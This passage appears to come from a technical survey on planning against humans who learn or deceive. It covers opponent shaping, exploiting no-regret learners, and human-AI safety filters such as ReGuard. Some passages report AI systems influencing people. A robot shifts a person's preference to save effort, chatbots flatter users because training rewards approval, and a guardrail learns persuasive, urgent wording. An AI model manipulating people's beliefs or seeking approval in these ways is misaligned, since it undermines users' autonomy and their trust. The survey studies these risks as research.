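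Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, place that paper among approaches that treat the interaction as a game. They object that the person in such a model only reacts, and may have learned nothing after many encounters. Mustafa and colleagues object to game-theoretic planners on practical grounds, because the computation grows rapidly with the number of road users and human drivers are often not the consistent, rational optimisers that the game assumes.

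The commuter's response a*(u) is different in the second week than in the first. A planner that keeps using the first week's responses assumes her habits don't change, even if it updates its forecast of her movements ten times a second.

### Learning as part of the state

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) treats the robot as the learner. Its method combines the physical state with an estimate of the person's goal and calculates the longest time the person could keep the robot from learning that goal.

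That calculation gives the time when the planner will know enough to choose a branch, which contingency planners leave unspecified. In the test, a self-driving car was turning left at an intersection while an oncoming car either went straight or turned left. The planner counted a goal as learned once its probability reached 90%. The simulated driver tried to delay this moment but eventually had to complete the manoeuvre. Without a restriction like this, an adversary could abandon any real goal and remain ambiguous indefinitely.

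The results are averages over starting positions and over both goals of the oncoming driver. A negative clearance indicates a collision.

| When the planner stops guarding against both goals | Initial belief | Distance left to target | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After a guessed 0.33 s | correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| After a guessed 0.33 s | uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
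| After a guessed 0.33 s | incorrect | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After the calculated worst-case time | correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| After the calculated worst-case time | uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| After the calculated worst-case time | incorrect | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

With the calculated time, the car kept almost as much clearance as when it guarded against both goals throughout, and it got closer to its target. The standard deviations of the clearances, 0.77 to 0.88 metres, were about as large as the averages, so the averages do not rule out collisions in individual runs.

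Tian and colleagues, who include Bajcsy, reversed the roles and made the person's learning part of the robot's planning state. Their robot shares control of a machine with a person who has a mistaken idea of how the machine works, for example, how much it lags. The person revises that idea with each observation, and the robot's commands affect what the person observes.

The robot cannot see what the person thinks, so Tian and colleagues inferred the person's learning rule from their actions. They assumed that the person's commands are roughly the best ones given what the person currently believes about the robot. A neural network models how that belief changes after each observation, and training adjusts the network until the commands it implies match the recorded ones. To make this computable, they approximated the robot as a linear system and the person's goals as quadratic penalties.

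The simulations compared planning with the inferred learning rule to planning with the true one. Some simulated people adjusted their beliefs a little after every observation, while others ignored small surprises. In both cases, a robot that planned with the inferred rule corrected people's beliefs about as quickly as one that had the true rule, and much faster than people did on their own. It usually stopped intervening once the person understood the machine. In one task it never stopped, because the person ignored small surprises and so never corrected the last part of the error.

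The researchers then tested the method on people who steered a robot arm with finger gestures through a webcam. The arm had a simulated bias in one direction. Twelve people supplied data for the learning model. Another ten took part in the test, and each used the arm both with and without teaching, under different biases. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the bias, which made it easier to notice. With teaching, people's commands were significantly closer to the ideal ones (p = 0.001), but participants did not report that they had improved more or understood the robot better.

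The study shows that a robot can plan around real people's learning, at least in a task of about a minute with technically trained adults. The study used one average learning model for everyone, and Tian and colleagues warn that it may fail with people unlike those who supplied the data. The model also assumes that people ignore the robot's commands when they choose their own, so it doesn't cover a person who is trying to work out what the robot is doing, as a deceptive driver would.

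### Shaping an opponent's next lesson

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked how an artificial agent should act when it knows that the other agent is about to learn from those actions. Their method, LOLA, adds one term to an ordinary learning rule. A later paper on the method, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, calls influencing the other agent's learning in this way "opponent shaping".

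Suppose two agents play the same game again and again. One number, p, describes the first agent's policy and another, q, describes the second's. Their expected payoffs are V₁(p, q) and V₂(p, q). An ordinary learner changes its policy in whichever direction raises its own payoff, treating the other agent as fixed:

change in p = δ × ∂V₁/∂p

where δ is the size of its steps. A LOLA agent expects the second agent to take a step of this kind, with size η:

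Δq = η × ∂V₂/∂q

It therefore tries to raise its payoff after that step, which for a small step is approximately

V₁(p, q + Δq) ≈ V₁(p, q) + Δq × ∂V₁/∂q

The second agent's step Δq depends on p, because what the second agent learns depends on how the first one plays. Differentiating with respect to p, and treating ∂V₁/∂q as constant as Foerster and colleagues do, gives

change in p = δ × [∂V₁/∂p + η × ∂V₁/∂q × ∂²V₂/∂p∂q]

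The last factor measures how changing p affects the second agent's learning, and ∂V₁/∂q measures how much the first agent gains or loses when q changes. If either is zero, the extra term disappears and the first agent learns in the ordinary way.

An invented example shows the effect. Two delivery robots meet every day in a narrow corridor and choose how hard to push for space, p and q. Each gains from pushing when the other gives way and pays a growing cost for pushing hard:

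V₁ = p(1 − q) − p² and V₂ = q(1 − p) − q²

If both robots learn in the ordinary way, each settles at a push of 0.33 and a payoff of 0.111. For the first robot, the extra term is η × (−p) × (−1), or ηp. This is positive, so the first robot pushes harder, which teaches the other robot to back off. With η at 0.5, the first robot settles at a push of 0.50 and the second drops to 0.25. The first robot's payoff rises to 0.125, and the second's falls to 0.063.

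The main experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, players can support cooperation by rewarding it. Ordinary learners nonetheless learned to defect, with an average reward of about −2 per round. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Foerster and colleagues also ran a tournament between several learning methods, and LOLA had the highest average return in this game.

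The same term produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and bullying in the corridor, depending on the payoffs. Neither result guarantees safety, because LOLA improves an average over repeated play and does not restrict what can happen in a single encounter. In its basic form, it also requires the other agent's policy parameters, which no car has for a human driver. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates these parameters from behaviour, and its agents still learned to cooperate in a simple grid world.

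### Beliefs about beliefs

A planner that models what its opponent believes about it runs into an infinite regress. The planner has beliefs about the opponent, the opponent has beliefs about the planner that include what the planner believes about the opponent, and so on.

Interactive POMDPs stop the regress at a chosen depth. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the whole state of the world. The interactive version adds the other agent's beliefs and way of deciding to what is hidden. An agent at level 0 treats everyone else as part of the surroundings. An agent at level 1 assumes the others are at level 0, an agent at level 2 assumes they are at level 1 or below, and so on. Each extra level requires solving the problems of all the modelled agents at the level below, so the computation needed grows quickly.

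At the half-second crossing, a level-0 driver yields or turns by habit. A level-1 planner learns those habits and uses them to infer the driver's intention. A level-2 driver knows that the planner does this, so the driver gives clear signs of yielding until the planner's car can no longer stop, then turns. A level-3 planner would account for this trick by giving the signs less weight.

More depth does not always help, because a level-3 planner also treats an honest level-0 driver who is letting it through as untrustworthy. It may then stop at the edge of the zone while both wait. The best level for the planner is one above the driver's, but the driver's level is unknown.

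The belief-aware planner avoids part of this regress. It does not need to model how deeply the opponent reasons, because it guards against every admissible action, whatever the reason for it. But it uses a belief update to determine which actions are admissible, and the probabilities in that update describe how drivers behave at a particular level of reasoning.

LOLA has the same weakness in another form, because it assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent when the opponent learns any other way, as another LOLA agent does. Two LOLA agents each expect to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped, which *COLA* describes as "arrogant" behaviour. This can drive them away from stable outcomes that ordinary learners would keep.

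In the corridor, this happens as soon as both robots use the extra term. Each pushes harder to teach the other to back off, and both settle at 0.40 with a payoff of 0.080. Looking ahead helped the first robot when only it did so, but when both look ahead, each earns less than the 0.111 that two ordinary learners each got. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Foerster and colleagues found that an agent gained nothing more by reasoning one step deeper to exploit a LOLA agent. They tested this only among gradient-based learners, so the finding does not cover an opponent that searches for a completely different strategy.

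### How people may adapt to a cautious car

Drivers can learn from experience that a self-driving car always gives way, and take advantage of it without reasoning about beliefs. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni et al., 2022) models what happens over many encounters if cars use worst-case planning and people pursue their own short-term gain.

In their model, a person and a car each choose to be cooperative or aggressive. People learn the payoff of each choice and gradually shift towards the better one, but they don't notice small differences in the risk of a crash. The researchers prove that if the car always cooperates, the share of people who cooperate falls towards zero. The proof assumes only that, whatever one partner chooses, the other gets a higher payoff by choosing the opposite.

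The payoffs and risks come from simulating two vehicles on a narrow road with gravel on both sides. An aggressive driver keeps to the middle of the road at full speed and forces a cautious car onto the gravel.

| Person and car | Person's payoff | Car's payoff | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.078% |
| Person aggressive, car cooperative | 96.8 | 17.9 | 0.109% |
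| Person cooperative, car aggressive | 17.9 | 96.8 | 0.109% |
| Both aggressive | −69.2 | −69.2 | 0.147% |

If 90% of people start out cooperative and the car always gives way, the crash probability starts at about 0.081%. As people learn, it rises by about a third, to 0.109%, even though the car follows its safety analysis in each encounter throughout.

The remedy is to make the car less predictable. With these payoffs, a person does better by cooperating as long as the car gives way less than about 74% of the time. If the car gives way just under that often and everyone learns to cooperate, the crash probability is about 0.086%, which is lower than the risk that constant caution eventually produces but slightly higher than the risk at the start.

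Applying this remedy directly to real cars would be reckless, because an aggressive car in the model ignores its safety distance. The model counts only crashes caused by driving too fast on gravel, so it leaves out the collisions between the two vehicles that the safety distance is meant to prevent. The increase in risk depends on the situation. In two of the four versions that Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated, the always-cautious car was the safest choice even after people had learned to exploit it, because one vehicle going first was safer than both slowing down.

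Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues cite two experiments with people to support their assumption about human motives. In 2020, Shirado and Christakis placed computer players in a network of people who could cooperate with one another. When the computer players always cooperated, most people eventually stopped cooperating with them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported in 2019 that people cooperate less when they realise they are dealing with a machine. Both experiments used cooperation games, in which exploiting the machine carried no physical danger. They make it plausible that drivers will take advantage of cautious cars, but they don't show how many would do so or how soon.

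If drivers do adapt in this way, the mix of encounters changes, and a planner that only approximates worst-case safety, like the learned one in the road crossing, could more often meet the people it handles worst.

### Assistants that change what people think

A chatbot's outputs affect what a person knows, believes and intends, so the problem of a learning counterpart is harder to ignore than in traffic. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose analysing such systems with the same kind of game. Its state includes the state of the world, the AI system's internal representation of the interaction, and the person's internal state, which changes with each output, the person's own actions and what they observe elsewhere.

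In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. The reply "take a bowl" is harmless in itself, but if the child takes a metal bowl and a later step is to microwave it, the reply has started a dangerous sequence. A filter that checks each output separately would let the reply through, while one that accounts for where the conversation can lead would change it to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

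Bajcsy and Fisac define a failure as the violation of a critical need, such as a serious injury or financial ruin, at any time during the interaction. The system cannot observe the person's internal state, so the analysis works with the system's own representation z:

V(z) = max over outputs of min over allowable human actions of min{ safety margin, expected V(next z) }

The set of allowable human actions depends on z, just as a driver's admissible actions depend on the planner's belief. Designers can include everything a person could do in this set, or leave out actions such as knowingly causing harm.

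The filter built on this value works like Hu's safety filter, but it checks outputs to a person instead of a robot's movements. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if a system starts in a state the filter correctly classifies as safe, it will avoid failure as long as the person's actions are allowable.

In this theorem, "failure" means whatever the system represents as failure. If a remark humiliates someone and the system does not represent the humiliation, the theorem can hold even though the person is harmed. The guarantee also depends on the inference assumption, so it does not cover a person who acts outside the predicted set. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

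### Testing a guardrail that looks ahead

Bajcsy and Fisac's paper proposes a research programme but doesn't test a filter. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a simplified version and tested it in simulation. They used reinforcement learning to train their guardrail, ReGuard, a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B), to predict whether an action will lead to a failure later and to supply a safer one. They dropped the minimum over human actions from the equation, so training prepares the guardrail for the outcomes it meets there rather than for the worst thing a person might do.

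In the first test, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller with access to the simulation's exact state reached the goal in 85.2%. The best of the general-purpose models without special training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%, but newer models or more reasoning might close some of the gap.

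ReGuard's weakness was that it overestimated its ability to recover. When it failed after an action, it had identified that action as unsafe in advance only 56% of the time.

ReGuard also served as a filter on three other language models, where it was compared with a guardrail trained to judge whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. The other guardrail could only stop the car. Pairing it with a separate policy for steering away from danger did not improve the success rate much, even when that policy, used alone, was nearly as good as the exact controller. By the time failure was imminent, the car often could no longer avoid it, as happened with the crossing planner at 5 metres.

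In a second test, set in an online shop, the guardrail had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded in seven of eight cases, and the untrained model ReGuard was built from succeeded in five. Eight cases are too few to distinguish these methods.

The third test comes closest to the case where the system can change a person's mind. ReGuard advised a simulated driver, who made the final decision. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played two versions of the driver, one with no particular personality and one that took advice only if it seemed urgent.

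| Simulated driver | Advice | Reached goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular personality | none | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| No particular personality | from ReGuard | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Needs urgency | none | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Needs urgency | from ReGuard | 41.6% | 57.1% |

The prompt gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this test measured whether it could get the driver to take that action, not whether it could work out what was safe. It learned to word its advice differently for different drivers. For the driver who needed urgency, it stressed the obstacle's danger and put the recommended action in capital letters.

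These results support judging a guardrail's actions by their consequences. They provide little evidence about people who learn, because no people took part. The simulated drivers did not try to mislead the guardrail, and their underlying model stayed fixed. When ReGuard intervened, the second simulated driver received urgent warnings in capital letters 72% of the time. A real driver who received them that often might soon stop treating them as urgent.

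### When influence becomes manipulation

A model of how people learn can be used to mislead them as well as to teach them. In a simulation by Tian and colleagues, the person wanted to put an object in one tray, and the robot used its share of the control to change the person's mind. Although the robot had no instruction to influence anyone, it was rewarded for completing the task with little effort, and changing what the person wanted took the least effort.

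The influence was benign because the robot had accurate information that the other trays were too full. But the calculation would be the same if that information were wrong, or if the robot's designers preferred a particular tray for their own reasons. The people in the arm study changed how they acted without reporting a better understanding of the robot. A learner may not mind, but a customer whose preferences had shifted in the same way would have reason to object.

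Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that malicious or reckless developers could use their framework to build systems that exploit users. They also see sycophancy as a warning. Today's chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear because training rewards approval, and a system that planned many steps ahead could pursue approval, or someone else's interests, much more effectively.

One of their replies is that a safety filter needs only a set wide enough to contain all of a person's possible responses, not a prediction of the most likely one. Such a set is less useful to a manipulator than an accurate prediction, and it makes the analysis more likely to cover people whose behaviour is rare in the training data. This reply fits the game as Bajcsy and Fisac define it, but not ReGuard, which learned by trial and error what influenced two particular simulated drivers. The reply becomes weaker as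 a system models an individual more precisely in order to be less cautious.

Bajcsy and Fisac also argue that a secure filter, which unauthorised people could not remove or alter, would help to detect and limit misaligned behaviour in the system it monitors. It could detect and limit manipulation only if its definition of failure included being manipulated, which is harder to specify than a collision or an overspent budget. They say that such filters will require standards and regulatory oversight. Those would have to cover who may define the failures, since a company that profits from influencing its users could secure the filter and still not count that influence as a failure.

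## When a learner can be exploited in repeated games

Drivers who meet the same self-driving cars every day are playing a repeated game with them. Game theorists have studied when one player in such a game can exploit another that acts on predictions, and they have an exact condition for the simplest kind of game. In their terms, the car's planner would be the learner, the player that adapts, and the driver would be the optimiser, the player that plans against the learner.

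### Predicting from past frequencies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The learner wins if the coins match, and otherwise the optimiser wins. Suppose the learner plays whichever side the optimiser has shown more often so far, or heads when the counts are equal, and the optimiser knows this rule.

| Round | Optimiser's past heads and tails | Learner plays | Optimiser plays | Winner |
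|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | optimiser |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads | optimiser |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | tails | optimiser |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads | optimiser |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | heads | tails | optimiser |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | tails | heads | optimiser |

The learner loses every round, although it would have won three by always playing heads. Its counts are accurate, since the optimiser shows each side half the time, but they don't record that the optimiser shows tails exactly when the learner plays heads.

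This rule is called fictitious play. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that its one-player version is optimal when each round's payoffs come independently from the same unknown distribution. So a developer who tested it only against opponents that ignore the learner would have good reason to choose it.

A more sophisticated deterministic rule would not help, because an optimiser that knows the rule can compute the learner's next move. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos point out in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) that in matching pennies such an optimiser beats any deterministic learner in every round. A learner that tosses a fair coin each round wins half the rounds on average, whatever the optimiser does.

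Regret measures how much better the learner would have done by playing its best single action in every round, against the same moves by the other player. In the six rounds above, the regret is three wins. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent. Exponential weights is one such method. It chooses actions at random, favouring those that have had higher payoffs so far. Hartline's bound limits its expected regret to at most 0.053 per round after 1,000 rounds, for two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1.

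### Using a secret reveals it

In the 1960s, Aumann and Maschler introduced repeated games in which, unlike in matching pennies, one player knows a fact that the other does not. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains their theory with an example in which the world is in state A or state B, each with probability 1/2. The state never changes, and only the informed player knows it. In every round, the informed player chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. The table gives the informed player's payoff, which is also the other player's loss.

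| Row | State A, Left | State A, Right | State B, Left | State B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both players see the row and column after each round, but the uninformed player does not see the payoff.

The informed player could use its knowledge openly, playing Top in state A and Bottom in state B. The uninformed player has to guess in the first round, so the informed player earns 1/2 on average in that round. But the row it plays reveals the state, so from then on the uninformed player chooses Right in state A and Left in state B, and the informed player earns nothing.

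If the informed player instead ignores its knowledge and chooses each row with probability 1/2, it earns 1/4 per round on average, whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, using the knowledge openly earns 0.5 in total, while concealing it earns 2.5. Concealing it for nine rounds and using it in the last earns slightly more, 2.75, because the other player has no later rounds in which to benefit from the information. As the game gets longer, this final gain matters less and the best possible average falls towards 1/4, so concealment is optimal in the long run.

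If the uninformed player assigns probability p to state A, the informed player can earn p(1 − p) per round without revealing anything about the state. This payoff is highest, at 0.25, when the uninformed player considers both states equally likely, and falls to 0.09 when p is 90%. This is one reason to expect deceivers to keep both states seeming equally likely, as the trained opponents in the road-crossing simulations seemed to do.

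In another of Renault's examples, however, the informed player earns nothing if the uninformed player keeps believing that both states are equally likely. The uninformed player has one good reply if it is sure of state A, another if it is sure of state B, and a third if both are equally likely. None of these works well if it thinks one state is 75% likely. The informed player therefore reveals part of what it knows. It picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4 in state A, reverses these probabilities in state B, and then repeats the chosen row forever. The uninformed player's belief in state A moves to 75% or 25% and stays there, and the informed player earns 1 per round, compared with 0 in the long run if it revealed everything or nothing.

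Aumann and Maschler's main theorem covers both examples. It uses a curve showing how much the informed player can earn without revealing anything, for each belief the other player might hold. The long-run value of the game is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above this one. At beliefs where the two curves meet, the informed player should reveal nothing. Where the first curve is below the concave one, the informed player should reveal just enough to move the other player's belief to a point where the curves meet.

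In this theory, the informed player cannot push the uninformed player's belief in a chosen direction on average, because the average of a correct Bayesian belief's possible next values equals its present value. The informed player can hold the belief at 50% by revealing nothing, but cannot reliably lower it from 80% to 50%. Renault notes, though, that the uninformed player needs to know the informed player's strategy to compute this belief. A planner that applies a fixed model of ordinary drivers to a deceptive one lacks that knowledge, so its belief can drift wherever the deceiver wants, as it did in the half-second crossing.

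### Limiting losses without learning the secret

The uninformed player can hold the informed player to the long-run value without working out the state. It tracks the share of rounds that ended in Top-Left, which is the informed player's average payoff if the state is A, and the share that ended in Bottom-Right, which is the informed player's average payoff if the state is B. It tries to keep both shares at or below 1/4, so that the informed player averages no more than 1/4 in either state.

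If only the Top-Left share is too high, the column player plays Right, which cannot add to that share. If only the Bottom-Right share is too high, it plays Left. If both are too high, it chooses at random, giving more probability to the column that cannot add to the larger excess. For example, if the Top-Left share is 0.35 and the Bottom-Right share is 0.30, they exceed the limit of 0.25 by 0.10 and 0.05, so it plays Right with probability 2/3 and Left with probability 1/3.

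This rule comes from Blackwell's work on approachability, the study of when a player can steer several long-run averages into a target region at once. Renault credits Kohlberg with showing in 1975 that the rule is optimal in Aumann and Maschler's games. In this example, the expected excess over 1/4 after T rounds is at most 2/√T, which is 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

The rule, like a worst-case planner, uses no belief that the informed player could manipulate. It differs from a worst-case planner in that it accepts individual losses and corrects for them later.

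### What an optimiser can earn without deception

In Aumann and Maschler's games, one player's gain is the other's loss, whereas in traffic both drivers lose if they crash. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much an optimiser can earn against a learner in repeated games with any payoffs.

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. Earning this amount requires no deception. The optimiser exploits the learner if it earns more than the Stackelberg value per round and the advantage does not vanish as the game gets longer.

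| Learner and game | What the optimiser can earn per round in the long run |
|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | At least about the Stackelberg value |
| No-regret learner, payoffs that always add up to the same total | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| No-regret learner with only two actions | No more than the Stackelberg value |
| No-swap-regret learner, any game | No more than the Stackelberg value |
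| Mean-based learner with three actions | More than the Stackelberg value in some games |

The first result assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. A mean-based learner gives very little probability to any action whose total past payoff is far below that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other common no-regret methods are mean-based.

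According to the second result, an optimiser cannot exploit a no-regret learner in the long run in a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are fully opposed. The learner in matching pennies lost every round because counting frequencies is not a no-regret method. Exploitation is a more serious problem when the players' interests partly overlap, because the optimiser can then reward the learner for forming habits and exploit those habits later.

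### A learner with no regret that still loses

Deng and colleagues show this with the following game. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a payoff that can be arbitrarily close to zero.

| Optimiser's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it a positive average payoff.

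Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the column with the highest total past payoff, starting with Left. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501 to 550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

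Middle's total falls to −500 over the first 500 rounds. It then gains 1 per round but reaches 0 only at the end, so the learner never chooses it. The optimiser earns 0.9 per round, far above the Stackelberg value. The same plan works against a learner that uses exponential weights, although that learner would change columns gradually instead of all at once.

The learner's total payoff is 0. Always playing Middle or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −450, so the learner has no regret. Its mistake shows up only in the 450 rounds when it played Right, where playing Middle would have earned a total of 450.

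Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is the most the learner could have gained by picking a replacement for each action and using it in every round where it played that action. The learner in this example has a swap regret of 450, which it would have gained by replacing Right with Middle. As Hartline explains, a learner that controls swap regret starts a fresh record when it changes to a new action. It would see within the first few rounds of playing Right that Middle has a higher payoff, because the 500 old rounds would not outweigh the new ones.

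Deng and colleagues also describe the optimiser's task as a control problem. The state is the learner's total past payoffs, which the optimiser changes by choosing actions. Similarly, a belief-aware planner treats its own belief as a state that an opponent can steer.

In two-player games with a fixed table of payoffs, a no-regret learner is unexploitable in every game exactly when its swap regret vanishes. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that this condition is necessary by showing that if a learner's swap regret does not vanish, there is some game in which an optimiser can keep earning more than its Stackelberg value. A learner with high swap regret may still not be exploitable in the particular game it plays.

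A learner that adapts quickly can still be exploited. Fikioris and colleagues describe a standard method, online gradient ascent, that has low regret over every stretch of rounds, so it adapts well whenever the other player's behaviour changes. Yet in a game with three actions for each player and a Stackelberg value of 1/3, an optimiser earns about 1/2 per round against it by waiting until the learner has almost fully committed to one action, then switching. An opponent exploits the same kind of commitment when it waits until a replanning car can no longer stop, then turns.

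Low swap regret also protects some learners more slowly than others, because an error that barely affects the learner can greatly benefit the optimiser. In one of Hartline's games, the Stackelberg value is 0, and a mistake that lowers the learner's payoff by ε can give the optimiser 1. If ε is 0.01, a learner whose average swap regret has already fallen to 0.005 may still give the optimiser 0.5 per round.

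*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that when the other player is also learning, a player who protects itself by requiring low swap regret, instead of ordinary low regret, may earn less.

### Calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that a learner can achieve low swap regret by acting on calibrated forecasts. Events given a 70% probability by such forecasts happen about 70% of the time.

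We can see why this works by grouping the rounds by forecast. The learner plays the best reply to the forecast in each group, so if the optimiser's actual behaviour there matches the forecast, no other action would have done better. This is true of every group, so the learner could not have gained by replacing one action with another. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) bounds a player's swap regret in terms of its calibration error.

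The learner in the 1,000-round game can be described as forecasting the optimiser's moves from their past frequencies. When the learner changed to Right, Bottom made up about 9% of past rounds, and this share rose to 50% by the end. But the optimiser played Bottom in all 450 rounds after the change.

A planner can be exploited even when its forecasts are right on average. Suppose a driver turns in half of all encounters, and the planner forecasts a 40% chance of turning whenever the driver is about to turn and 60% whenever the driver is about to yield. The average forecast is 50%, which matches how often the driver turns, but if the planner goes whenever the forecast is below 50%, it goes every time the driver turns. Fikioris and colleagues show that an optimiser can exploit forecasts like these, which fall on the wrong side of a decision threshold even though their errors cancel overall.

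Fully calibrated forecasts are hard to produce when there are many quantities to predict. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) reports that the total error of the best known methods for forecasting d quantities grew as T^(2d/(2d+1)) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would bring the average error down to 0.01 for one quantity but only to about 0.5 for ten, and a trajectory predictor forecasts many more than ten.

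Researchers have therefore looked for forecasts that are calibrated only where calibration affects a decision. In an ordinary repeated game, grouping the rounds by the learner's response instead of by the full forecast is enough. A planner that only chooses between braking and holding speed would then need only two groups, however detailed its forecasts were.

### Budgets, hidden types and several learners

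The results so far treat each round as separate. Fikioris and colleagues (2026) study players with a limited budget for the whole game, so an expensive action now leaves less for later rounds. No learner can then guarantee low regret against every opponent, because it cannot know whether to spend or save. Fikioris and colleagues still construct a learner that an optimiser cannot exploit and that has low regret whenever the optimiser keeps to a fixed mix of actions for long periods.

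The learner needs two kinds of calibration because, when it has budgets to meet, the kind that prevents exploitation can leave it too cautious. Two different forecasts may lead to the same conservative action, and their errors may cancel out. The learner then never discovers that a more rewarding action would stay within its budgets on average.

An encounter between two cars also involves a series of moves and a hidden type, which a single payoff table does not capture well. Ordinary swap regret is too weak for such games. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) define a stricter version, profile swap regret, and prove that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent exploitation in a broad class of games.

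Several learners can be exploitable together even if none of them would be exploitable alone. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves this for learners that each have low swap regret but choose their random actions independently. The paper's example is sellers facing the owner of an online marketplace. Cars from different manufacturers facing the same driver would be in a similar position. The learners can protect themselves with a joint method, but they must then compute an equilibrium among themselves in every round. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can provide this protection in every game.

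Computing the best way to exploit a learner can be hard too. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan against exponential weights in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of mean-based learners. These results offer a learner little protection, because an opponent can exploit it without the best plan, for example by playing Top for half the game and Bottom for the rest, which takes no computation.

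Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, an optimiser can get close to the best possible result by choosing its best reply to the learner's current mix of actions. The learner's regret limits the optimiser's gain, but the optimiser can still gain while the learner is adjusting. Part of this gain comes from the time the learner takes to abandon poor actions, and part from its delayed response to changes in the optimiser's play.

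### Why a good average does not prevent a collision

These guarantees allow losses as long as they become rare. Suppose a car earns 1 for each safe encounter and 0 for each collision, and uses exponential weights to choose between two driving styles. Over 10,000 encounters, the bound allows an expected regret of up to 2 × √(10,000 × ln 2), or about 167 more collisions than the better style would have had. That is less than 2% of encounters, and the percentage falls as the number of encounters grows.

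Calibration also limits what an opponent can gain from deception over many encounters but does not prevent any particular collision, as in the earlier example of the ten drivers who mimicked yielding.

Regret also compares the learner's actions with alternatives while holding the other player's moves fixed. This makes sense if each round starts afresh. But if the crossing planner had braked earlier, its next position would have been different, and the opponent would have faced a slower car and might have moved differently. In Hartline's account of the classical model, an action affects only the current round's payoff, whereas on the road an action at 10 metres determines whether the car can stop at 5 metres. Even the learner in the budget game always has an action that loses nothing, but a car that can no longer stop does not.

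A collision also removes the informed player's reason to avoid using the secret. In Aumann and Maschler's example, using it hurts the informed player later because the other player remembers it in every later round. A driver who wants to cause a crash does not need any later rounds, so, as in the last of the ten rounds, the driver's incentive is to conceal the secret until it is most useful and then use it. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends Aumann and Maschler's analysis beyond long-run averages, but only to payoffs that no finite number of rounds can affect, so it does not cover a rule that counts a single collision as failure.

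Randomising also gives weaker protection here. It works in matching pennies because the optimiser must choose before it sees the learner's coin. In the safety games that Hu and colleagues solve, the opponent can react to the planner's current action, so the planner gains nothing by randomising. If going is unsafe and stopping is safe, a planner that goes half the time is still unsafe.

The theory is more useful for decisions where a planner's mistakes are tolerable. A car might use a low-swap-regret method to decide how long to yield before going, while a separate shield, like the one described earlier, rules out dangerous actions.

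### Hidden information and moving bodies

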